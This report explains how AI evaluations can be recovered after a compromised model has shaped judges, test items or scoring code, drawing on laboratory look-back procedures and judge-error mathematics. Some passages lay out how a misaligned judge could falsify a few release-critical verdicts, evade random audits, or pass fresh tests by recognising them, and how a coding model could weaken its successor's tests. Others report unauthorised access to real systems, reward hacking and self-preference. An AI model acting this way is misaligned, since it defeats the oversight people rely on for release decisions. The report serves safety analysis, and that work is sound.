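# Recovering AI evaluations after a compromised model shaped the judges and test sets

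## How AI models came to write and grade AI tests

An AI evaluation is a test that gives an AI model questions or tasks and turns its responses into a result, such as a percentage of correct answers or a rate of harmful behaviour. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a model is safe to release. The evaluation pipeline is everything between the question about the model and the reported result: the test items (single questions, tasks or scenarios), answer keys, rubrics (written criteria for grading), judges, scoring code and analysis. People once did nearly all of this work, but by 2026 AI models did much of it. In this report, a judge is an AI model that grades another model's outputs.

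A compromised model is one with a flaw, accidental or deliberate, that can distort the evaluations it helped build or grade. Discovering such a flaw casts doubt on earlier results, including those for models that have no such flaw. Measurement laboratories face a similar problem when they discover that an instrument was inaccurate, and they have a set procedure, called a look-back, for reviewing the results that relied on it.

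### From test item to reported score

Multiple-choice tests leave a model little room to distort the results. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 science questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. A short program puts each question to the model, compares its choice with an answer key and counts the matches. The program could still contain a mistake, but nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it, gives a score of 91.31%, averaged over five runs.

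Much of what developers now want to test does not fit this format. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on about 50 tasks that financial analysts do at work, roughly 80% of which produce a spreadsheet. No key can list every acceptable financial model of a company, so the grading relies mainly on rubrics that cover knowledge of finance, completeness, accuracy and presentation. Safety tests are even harder to grade because they often involve a model's behavior over a long conversation or a session at a computer, and the grader has to read all of it.

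Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes an automated behavioural audit in which one model tests another. Suppose the audit is checking whether the model takes actions without the human approval they require. It starts from a list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model turns a description into a test. It writes the instructions the model under study receives, plays the part of the user, introduces tools and often makes up their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. So even where a person wrote the scenario, the investigator wrote most of the text the model under study responds to.

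When the session ends, a judge reads the transcript and scores it against a rubric of several dozen dimensions, each with a short definition. For example, "approval-gate bypass" covers any action the model takes without the required human approval. Scoring code averages the scores over about 4,100 sessions, and analysts compare the averages with those of earlier models. Anthropic warns that the numbers are often hard to interpret in absolute terms, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, including those irrelevant to the scenario.

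The result then informs the release decision, alongside expert opinion and outside testing. It can be hard to reconstruct how much any one score counted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk determinations as "a function of vibes", saying the company gathers a lot of data and then forms an impression.

The volume of material explains much of the move to AI judges. At half an hour per session, a person would need 2,050 hours, about a working year, to read 4,100 sessions. Half an hour is probably too little, since one session can contain dozens of conversations. A comparison with three earlier models would take three more working years.

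### One model in several places

For the 5.1 audit, Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, as the judge and as one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Mythos 5 without the usual safety training. Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and had it review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, the part of the system card that covers whether the model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but had some reservations about what it left out.

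Anthropic presents this review as an experimental extra source of assurance, and it did bring out some useful details, including that staff had corrected one comparison after finding a bug in an evaluation. But it gives little protection against a flaw in Mythos 5 itself. A model with a blind spot for some kind of misconduct might fail to provoke it as investigator, fail to mark it down as judge, and then fail to notice its absence when reviewing the draft. Mythos 5 was also among the models compared, so it graded transcripts of its own behaviour. Both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored better than it did on overall misaligned behaviour, so any bias in its own favour was too small to put it ahead.

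Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge behaviour during training by looking for episodes in which a model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward for doing so. On a large family of coding tasks, the rate of such episodes was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1, against 0.12% to 0.44% for the previously released Claude models tested, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison fairer, because a judge that is too strict with every model does not change their order. However, a serious flaw in Opus 4.8 would cast doubt on all of these results.

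The practice continued with the next release, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts went through a further stage of automated grading. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. The judge scored, among other things, evaluation awareness, meaning whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. As relayed in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

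A score of 6 means that the judge connected the awareness to a concrete choice. It does not indicate whether that choice was better or worse than the one the model would have made otherwise, and cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The 43% figure, which bears on how far readers can trust the audit, also came from a judge.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 disclosure

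Models also work on the software used to run the tests. In section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Staff used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read, edit and run software. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. It added that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

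Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it believes its current standard training methods are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

Critics called this circular. If a model has helped to repair the tests, then a clean result on those tests is weak evidence that the model can be trusted with the repairs. Some arithmetic makes the point more precise. Let *p* be the probability, before any testing, that the model has dangerous hidden goals, and let *q* be the probability that the tests come back clean if it does. Assume for simplicity that a model without such goals always gets a clean result. After a clean result, the probability of hidden goals is

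*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

This example uses an illustrative value of 2% for *p*. If the tests would catch nine in ten misaligned models, *q* is 0.1 and a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 0.2%. If a misaligned model could rig the tests completely, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 2%, so the case that the model is aligned rests entirely on Anthropic's confidence in its training methods.

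The true value of *q* depends on which code Opus 4.6 changed and which evaluations ran on that code, but the disclosure lists neither. The disclosure also refers to infrastructure for measuring capabilities, whereas evidence about misaligned goals comes mainly from the alignment assessment. If that infrastructure and the alignment assessment shared no code that the model had repaired, the objection is much weaker. A list of the changes and the evaluations that depended on each would resolve much of the dispute.

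Other evidence came from outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, and from an Anthropic survey of 16 of its own staff. None of those surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at Anthropic, given the tools available then or soon after. The survey is evidence about what the model could do, but it reveals little about the model's goals. Outside tests for hidden goals are also limited, because artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them. Reviewers quoted in *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong essay, gave this reason for rating the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

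Anthropic has since made a broader argument, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), that its newer models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of the training it actually used, and the alignment assessment. This argument is harder to dismiss as circular, since only the alignment assessment consists of tests on the models in question. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models came partly from evaluations too, and if those models helped run their own evaluations, some of the same doubt applies.

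Neither of the reasons Anthropic gave in February covers honest mistakes. A model with no hidden goals can still break a scoring script, and a tired engineer might approve the change.

### Four kinds of compromise

Systematic bias is an error that goes in the same direction whenever some feature is present. Mythos 5.1, for example, grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, which Anthropic had not seen in a new model since Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that used it as a judge and told it which model wrote each transcript would slightly favor Claude models over their rivals, even if all the code worked as intended.

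A technical fault is a part of the pipeline that does not work as designed, such as a wrong entry in an answer key or a program that cuts off long responses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a serious fault that affected four cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In all four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. This fault was in the test environment, not in a judge, but a model that writes or repairs evaluation code can introduce the same sort of mistake.

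Outside tampering is done by someone who wants a false result. An attacker might alter a rubric, corrupt the data used to train a judge, or hide instructions to the judge in the text it will grade. The judge may work normally until it encounters the words or situation the attacker chose.

A misaligned model could deliberately distort evaluations without an intruder's involvement. A judge might pass a dangerous model because that model shares its goals, or a coding model might weaken a test that its successor would otherwise fail. Such motives remain hypothetical, and Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Fable 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance on evaluations and no long-running strategic deception. But models are getting better at acting undetected, and Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at carrying out a side task without detection.

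The kind of compromise determines what a check can reveal. Suppose that people re-grade 400 transcripts, drawn at random from 4,100, and disagree with the judge on 20 of them. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. That estimate also applies to the transcripts nobody re-graded, because accidental errors don't depend on which transcripts are checked. Bias is a little harder to detect, because the sample has to include the feature that triggers it and someone has to think of comparing cases with and without that feature.

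A misaligned judge could do damage with far fewer errors. Suppose it falsified only five of the 4,100 verdicts, choosing five that would have stopped a release. A random sample of 400 would miss all five about 60% of the time. Even if the sample caught one, the estimated error rate would be 0.25%, which looks excellent. Accidental errors can be just as rare, but they would seldom all fall on the most important transcripts. Testing a judge on specially prepared cases may be worse than sampling old transcripts, because a judge that recognises the test can grade honestly until it ends, no matter how many cases it includes. A judge that an attacker has tampered with could also pass if the test never includes the attacker's trigger.

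When people first find a flaw, they may not know whether it was accidental or deliberate. A bug that inflates the scores of the model that wrote the code looks the same either way.

The search that followed the cybersecurity incidents gives some idea of the work involved. Anthropic began with roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Claude therefore did most of the close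 reading in a search for misconduct by Claude models. A developer that discovers a compromised model in its evaluation pipeline faces a similar search, and must decide which past results are suspect and how much of the work to redo.

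## What measurement laboratories do when an instrument was wrong

A laboratory that discovers that an instrument was faulty has to work out which of its earlier results it can still trust. This happens often enough in manufacturing, medicine and forensic science that standards bodies and regulators have written rules for it.

### Calibration and traceability

Calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference of known value and uncertainty. To calibrate a balance, for example, a technician puts a weight of known mass on the pan and records the reading. Correcting the balance afterwards is a separate step, called adjustment.

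The known weight also needs calibrating against a more accurate weight, which in turn is calibrated against an even more accurate one. This chain ends at a national measurement institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ties it to the official definition of the kilogram. A result is called traceable if it has such a chain behind it. OLAS's *Metrological traceability of measurement results* (2025), a policy document from Luxembourg's accreditation body, requires the chain to be documented and unbroken, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty of the final measurement.

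If the errors at each link in the chain are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. Links of 0.01 g, 0.03 g and 0.1 g give √(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.1²), or about 0.105 g, so the least accurate comparison accounts for nearly all of the total. A missing link is worse than an inaccurate one, because the total can't be calculated. NIST's *Traceability RISK Assessment Form* (2022) lists the chain as one of seven elements of traceability, along with others such as documented procedures, competent staff and continuing checks that the measurements remain valid.

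An instrument is out of tolerance when a check shows that its error exceeds the permitted limit. The laboratory's next steps depend on the as-found data, which the technician records before touching the instrument, and the as-left data, recorded after any adjustment. As-found data show how wrong the instrument was while people were using it. If the technician adjusts the instrument before recording them, the laboratory knows that its past results are doubtful but can't tell how large the errors were.

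### What the rules require

Clause 7.10 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the main international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers faulty work. A laboratory must have a procedure that sets out who is responsible and what they will do, which can include stopping work and withholding reports. It must assess how serious the problem is, including the effect on earlier results, and decide whether the work is acceptable. Where necessary, it must notify customers and recall work. It must also define who can authorise work to resume.

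ISO 13485 is the quality standard for medical device manufacturers. Under clause 7.6, a company that finds its measuring equipment out of specification must assess and record whether its earlier measurements were valid, then take appropriate action on the equipment and any affected product. The clause also requires companies to validate measurement software, whose nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is scoring code, before first use and, as appropriate, after changes.

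The US rule for clinical laboratories, 42 CFR 493.1282, is more specific about how far back to look. These laboratories test control materials, which have known contents, alongside patients' samples. If the controls or calibration materials fail, the laboratory must evaluate every patient result from the failed run "and since the last acceptable test run" (quoted from FindLaw's *Standard*), not just those that look odd. A related rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the procedure manual to state what staff will do when calibration or controls fail.

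### The look-back, step by step

The rules leave most of the method to the laboratory. *As-Found*, a guide for engineers from *In Compliance Magazine*, suggests finding out what was out of tolerance, when, and where and how people used the instrument. Each answer should reduce the number of doubtful results before anyone starts detailed calculations.

The laboratory first stops using the instrument and holds any reports it has not sent, so that the number of suspect results stops growing. It then uses the as-found data to determine the size of the error across the instrument's whole range, not just at the reading that failed. In the magazine's example, a technician checks a voltmeter every 200 volts and finds it wrong only at 1,000. Readings up to 800 volts are probably sound, and those between 800 and 1,000 are in doubt.

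The laboratory next identifies the last known good point, the latest time at which a check showed the instrument to be sound. This is often the previous calibration, but it can be a more recent check. If a factory calibrates a voltmeter once a year and also tests it every quarter against a precise voltage source, a good result three months ago cuts the doubtful period from twelve months to three.

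The laboratory must then list every result the instrument produced after that point. Look-backs often fail at this step. A factory may have 50 identical meters that staff carry between production lines, with no record of which meter tested which product. Even if the calibration certificates are excellent, nobody can connect them to the goods. *As-Found* warns that a gap in the usage log can halt the whole evaluation.

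For the results that remain, the laboratory judges whether the error was material, meaning large enough to change a decision that the result supported. A meter can fail its maker's specification and still have been accurate enough for the job. *What “Out of Tolerance” Really Means in Regulated Calibration*, a guide from SIMCO, which sells calibration services, therefore recommends comparing the error with the tolerance of the process the meter was used in. Staff can be tempted to conclude that nothing was affected, because any other answer creates more work, so they should record their reasoning even when they find no effect.

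If some decisions could change, the laboratory notifies the people who relied on them and recalls the reports or products. It also repairs or replaces the instrument, recalibrates it and looks for the cause of the fault. An authorized person then approves the instrument's return to service.

### A balance set with the wrong weight

Suppose a food factory uses a weight marked 1,000 g to adjust a balance until it displays 1,000 g, and later learns that the weight's true mass is 1,000.8 g. Every reading after the adjustment equals the true mass multiplied by 1,000/1,000.8, so a package that contains 500 g reads 499.6 g.

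The factory accepts packages between 498 g and 502 g. Near those limits, the true weight is about 0.4 g more than the recorded weight, with the following effect on its decisions:

| Recorded weight | Decision at the time | True weight | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 497.6 g | Reject | Below 498 g | Reject |
| 497.6 to 498 g | Reject | 498 to 498.4 g | Accept |
| 498 to 501.6 g | Accept | 498.4 to 502 g | Accept |
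| 501.6 to 502 g | Accept | 502 to 502.4 g | Reject |
| Above 502 g | Reject | Above 502.4 g | Reject |

Only packages recorded within 0.4 g below either limit could have been wrongly accepted or rejected. If the factory weighed 10,000 packages and the recorded weights followed a normal distribution with a mean of 500 g and a standard deviation of 1 g, it wrongly accepted about 320 packages and wrongly rejected about 145. More than 95% of its decisions were still correct, even though all 10,000 readings were wrong.

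The factory can identify those packages without reweighing anything, because it recorded each weight. If it had recorded only "accept" or "reject", all of the roughly 9,500 accepted packages would be suspect, and the factory would have to find and reweigh them to identify the 320.

The new figure for the weight is also uncertain. If 1,000.8 g is accurate to within 0.1 g, the error on a 500 g package is between 0.35 g and 0.45 g, and a careful review would use the larger value. The factory should also find every other balance that staff adjusted with the same weight, since those balances all have the same error.

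Checking the balance every morning with that weight would not have revealed the problem. The display would have read exactly 1,000 g each time, and the factory would have had a long record of successful checks. Only a weight with a separate history could have exposed the error.

### A skipped thermometer check: *State v. Cassidy*

The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) also depended on the need for an independent reference. The case concerned the Alcotest, a machine that estimates a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample. State police calibrated each machine every six months. A coordinator heated solutions of known alcohol content to about 34°C, roughly the temperature of human breath, and used the vapour in place of a breath sample. The coordinator then had to use a NIST-traceable thermometer to confirm that each solution was within 0.2 degrees of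 34°C.

Prosecutors charged one coordinator with skipping the thermometer check on three breath-testing machines and falsely certifying that he had done it. If those certificates were false, the ones he had signed for other machines were doubtful too, and the state identified 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated.

An expert witness, Andreas Stolz, testified that an undetected error of one degree would shift the alcohol reading by 7%. That is enough to turn a true 0.075% into 0.080%, the legal limit. (The opinion gives the false reading as 0.082%, which would require an error of about 9%.)

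The state argued that the missing check did no harm. Two other probes measured the solution's temperature during calibration, and the state claimed that an error would go undetected only if ten things went wrong at once. The special master, a retired judge appointed to hear the evidence, found that three fairly minor errors would be enough, and that they could plausibly coincide, though not often.

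Draeger, the company that made the Alcotest, had supplied and calibrated both probes. If its laboratory had worked from a wrong temperature, the probes could have agreed with each other and both been wrong. Thomas Brettell, the scientist who designed the calibration procedure, testified that he had added the outside thermometer to protect against "a bias or an error in Draeger's laboratory". An AI developer that uses one model to grade transcripts and a closely related model to check the grades has a similar weakness.

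The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the traceable thermometer were inadmissible, though it did not find that any particular reading was wrong. Every temperature measurement has some uncertainty, as Stolz explained, and a laboratory can allow for it if it knows the amount. Without the traceable thermometer, nobody knew the amount. The state had to show that the tests were reliable, and it could not say how much the missing check had reduced their reliability. A developer that cites a suspect evaluation as evidence that its model is safe has a comparable burden, and it would not meet that burden by saying it found no errors if nobody had a way to find them.

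The court ordered the state to notify everyone affected. Because the state had waited about a year to tell defendants about the problem, the court relaxed the five-year limit on challenging old convictions. It also urged the state to have coordinators record the thermometer readings in future. The court vacated the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty based only on the Alcotest result and had died before the ruling.

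Resolving the other cases was a larger job. In a January 2019 order, the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019) noted that more than 13,000 of the 20,667 cases had ended in findings of guilt. It appointed another retired judge to manage the decided cases statewide, with power to dismiss them.

### A DNA analyst who altered her own data

The breath tests were in doubt because a check was missing. At the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the person who produced the results had changed them, so that case is closer to that of a compromised judge.

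In September 2023 an intern working on an unrelated research project noticed an impossible entry in the records of a 2018 case. The laboratory's instrument copies DNA repeatedly until it can detect it, then reports how many copying cycles that took and estimates the quantity of DNA. A sample can't have one figure without the other, but this one had a cycle count for male DNA and no quantity. *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024), the bureau's internal affairs report, describes how reviewers then found many more gaps in the work of the same analyst, Yvonne Woods. They concluded that she had edited the spreadsheets after exporting them from the instrument.

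Many of Woods's edits were to controls. Analysts process a reagent blank, a tube of chemicals with no sample in it, alongside the evidence. Any DNA in the blank suggests contamination, which the analyst must investigate and document. Woods deleted figures for some blanks and reduced others by several orders of magnitude, so that a colleague reviewing the work would see nothing to investigate. She also removed figures for evidence samples. According to JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026), she reported to police in more than 30 sexual assault cases that no male DNA had been detected, although the samples needed further analysis.

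ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026) describes an arrest affidavit alleging that she told investigators she had changed data to complete cases more quickly. Her false results were therefore more likely in cases where proper work would have taken extra time. An AI model that takes shortcuts on difficult grading could leave a similar pattern, grading easy cases well and showing no problems in the controls.

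The reviewers looked for a last known good point, which they called a "bookend". At first, the earliest altered data they found dated from 2009, so they went back one more year, to 2008. The bureau's electronic records also began that year, and everything older was on paper. The bureau eventually decided to review all of the roughly 10,800 DNA cases Woods worked on in 29 years, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026).

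Early counts of affected cases were far too low. The bureau knew of just over 30 at the end of September 2023 and 652 by January 2024. The Denver Gazette's *CBI finds more than 1,000 cases impacted by DNA mishandling* (2024) gives 1,003 at the end of the full review. The count had reached at least 1,045 by June 2026, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Reviewers could use the case files to detect missing figures, but they needed the instrument's original data to detect changed ones. The laboratory had not backed up all of that data, and staff had deleted some during routine maintenance.

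Colleagues had raised concerns long before. In 2018 a reviewer compared data taken directly from the instrument with Woods's spreadsheet and found missing values. Managers removed Woods from casework, but she was back by November. In a 2021 follow-up, a supervisor said nothing similar had happened since, but the later review found altered data from 2020. The laboratory passed an on-site accreditation assessment in April 2023, five months before the intern's discovery. Most people checking Woods's work relied on records she could edit, and Hassenstab was told that some of those records had changed after review.

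According to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor, the look-back took most of the bureau's DNA scientists off current cases in November and December 2023 and used about half of their time in 2024. The turnaround time for DNA cases rose from 281 days in mid-2023 to 527 days in February 2025, though resignations and extended leave had begun to slow the laboratory before the scandal. State lawmakers provided $3 million for retesting, but few people requested a retest. With the lawmakers' approval, the bureau used the money instead to send backlogged cases to private laboratories.

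The auditor did not assess how well the review had worked, because doing so might have interfered with the criminal case. The figure of 1,045 therefore rests mainly on the bureau's examination of its own files. Woods pleaded guilty to four felonies in June 2026 and received a ten-year sentence in September. At least one murder conviction has been overturned because of her misconduct.

### Where the comparison weakens

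The look-back requires the laboratory to have a more reliable reference to compare the suspect instrument with. AI evaluators sometimes have one. For example, a mathematics problem with a proven answer is a good reference regardless of which model grades the responses. But for deception, no institute maintains standard transcripts with official scores.

When a measurement has no convenient link to an international unit, OLAS accepts reference materials from a competent producer, comparison with a reference method, or a standard that everyone concerned has agreed to. The closest equivalent for a judge is a human-labelled reference set, a collection of outputs graded by people without help from the compromised model. But human graders disagree. If two careful graders give the same verdict on 90% of transcripts, and a judge agrees with one of them on 88%, it is hard to tell how many of the judge's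 disagreements are errors. The developer first has to decide whose verdict counts, and people outside the company may not accept its choice.

A judge's error also varies with the input. The faulty weight made every reading 0.08% too low, so one multiplication corrected them all. A judge might grade short conversations accurately but miss the same misconduct in a long coding session, or be lenient only when the input shows which company's model it is grading. It was reasonable to assume that the voltmeter was accurate between two good test points. Transcripts don't lie along a scale, so good results on two kinds are weak evidence that the judge is accurate on a third. An average error rate may be enough to correct an average score, but not to identify which verdicts were wrong.

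A balance also responds the same way to a test weight as to a package, but a model may recognise a test, as Mythos 5.2 often seemed to during its audit. A suspect judge could therefore pass a fresh calibration and still be unreliable. Its past work is better evidence, as it was for Woods, if someone independent re-examines it against the original data.

Other differences make AI evaluation easier to repair. Instruments drift, so a laboratory often can't tell when between two calibrations an error began. A judge with fixed weights doesn't drift, and its errors usually date from its first use or from a change to its instructions or code. A developer with good records can find that date and trace the affected results from there. Repeating the work is also easier. New Jersey could not test the same breath twice, but a developer that has kept its transcripts can rescore all of them with another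 judge.

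## How a flawed judge changes scores

A developer that finds a flaw in a judge first needs to know how far off the reported scores could be. Many safety results are rates, such as the share of a model's responses that break a rule, and a short equation relates the error in a rate to the judge's mistakes.

### The error equation

A judge can miss a violation, or it can flag an acceptable response. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of true violations it flags. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of acceptable responses it correctly passes. If the true violation rate is *r*, the judge correctly flags a share *Se* × *r* of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *r*). The reported rate, *p*, is the sum:

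*p* = *Se* × *r* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the true rate:

*r* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses from a model and flags 30 as violations. The developer will release the model only if the violation rate is below 5%, so the reported rate of 3% allows the release. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 2.2%, and releasing the model was the right decision. If the specificity is the same but the sensitivity is only 0.40, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.39, or about 5.1%, and the developer should have held the model back.

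The table shows what happens to the 1,000 responses in each case, with the counts rounded so that they add up.

| | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 22 | 51 |
| Violations the judge flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptable responses it flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Violations it missed | 2 | 31 |

After discovering a flaw in a judge, people have to recheck some of the responses it passed as well as those it flagged. Rechecking only the 30 flagged responses, a natural first step, wouldn't distinguish the good judge from the bad one, because about 20 of the flags are correct in both cases. The number of false flags depends almost entirely on specificity, which is the same in both columns. The 970 passed responses contain 2 violations in one case and 31 in the other.

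Specificity matters too, especially when violations are rare. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would flag about 30 of 1,000 acceptable responses, so a reported rate of 3% would be consistent with no violations. With a specificity of 0.96, the formula gives a negative result for the same reported rate. A negative rate is impossible, and usually means that the specificity estimate is too low or that chance has affected the counts.

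A judge generally overstates low violation rates and understates high ones. Lee and colleagues show that the switch happens at a rate of (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*). This is 9.1% for the better judge in the example and 1.6% for the worse one, so a reported rate of 3% is too high from the better judge and too low from the worse.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the judge with human graders, and those estimates have their own error. Suppose people have labelled 100 violations and 1,000 acceptable responses for this comparison. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.9% to 3.6% with the better judge, which is below the limit. With the worse judge, the interval is about 1.8% to 8.5%, so the developer could not tell whether the model passed.

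The second interval is wider mainly because the formula divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, called Youden's *J*. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that flags responses at random has a *J* of 0. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every other uncertainty.

The correction works even if the human-labelled responses contain a much higher share of violations than the evaluation did, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. That condition can easily fail, because sensitivity is an average over different kinds of violation. For example, a judge might catch 95% of violations in short chats but only 20% of those in long coding sessions. If 90% of the labelled violations come from chats, its measured sensitivity is 0.875. If the evaluation's violations are split evenly between chats and coding sessions, its sensitivity there is only 0.575. With 30 flags in 1,000 responses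 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected violation rate is 2.3% using the first sensitivity and 3.5% using the second.

### Errors that change the order of models

Developers also use judges to compare models. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, subtracting one error equation from the other gives

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = *J* (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

The gap between the models shrinks, but its sign stays the same as long as *J* is positive. If two models have true violation rates of 2% and 6%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99, the measured rates will average 1.8% and 3.3%. The ranking is still correct, although small samples could reverse it by chance. But both measured rates are under the 5% limit, so the release decision for the second model would be wrong.

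A judge error that favours one model damages comparisons more than one that affects all models equally. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses from either of two models. It catches 90% of violations by a model whose true violation rate is 4%, but only 40% of those by a model whose true rate is 6%. The measured rates are then 4.6% and 3.3%, so the worse model looks safer.

Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity does not fix the ranking, because it divides the reported gap by a single *J*, which makes the gap larger and leaves its sign unchanged. If the developer assumes a sensitivity of 0.90 for both models here, the corrected rates are 4.0% and 2.6%, and the worse model still ranks first.

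*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this with real data. Two judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made it appear 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval well away from zero. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

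Fiedler's experiment covers only two models and two judges, but it shows that the reversal can occur. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake even though it comes from the same family as Gemma 3. Unequal error therefore doesn't have to come from a judge favouring models from its own family. A developer has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model being compared.

### Self-preference

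Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's outputs may deserve the higher scores.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way to measure a judge's bias toward its own model family can be badly misleading. Four families of older open-weight models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, judged pairs of responses to 194 prompts. No judge graded its own output, so the experiment tested whether judges favored their family rather than themselves. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen was biased by 16 percentage points and Yi was not biased at all. But the bias scores had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of each family's responses. Qwen's score was high largely because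 it wrote the best responses, and Yi showed no bias because its responses were the worst.

A better comparison keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge. Awuni and colleagues compared how each family's responses did with that family's own judge and with the other three. Responses did better with their own family's judge, by 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. This advantage did not shrink when they controlled for human verdicts on some of the same pairs, although the two human graders agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

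The average advantage, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an AI judge, so a bias of that size could easily change a ranking. Swapping the order of the two responses also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs. That error mostly cancels out between models if every model's responses appear first equally often, but family preference does not.

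Question difficulty accounts for more of the apparent bias. Earlier researchers counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to grade it, and so may guess. As a control, they replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement.

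In 2,261 comparisons where Qwen 2.5 7B had written the worse response, it gave its own response a 37.6% chance of winning on average, only 4.9 percentage points above the control. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference the earlier methods had measured. The verdicts behind that 90% are still wrong, but the judge would make similar mistakes about any model's bad answers, so they make strong and weak models look more alike without favouring the judge in particular.

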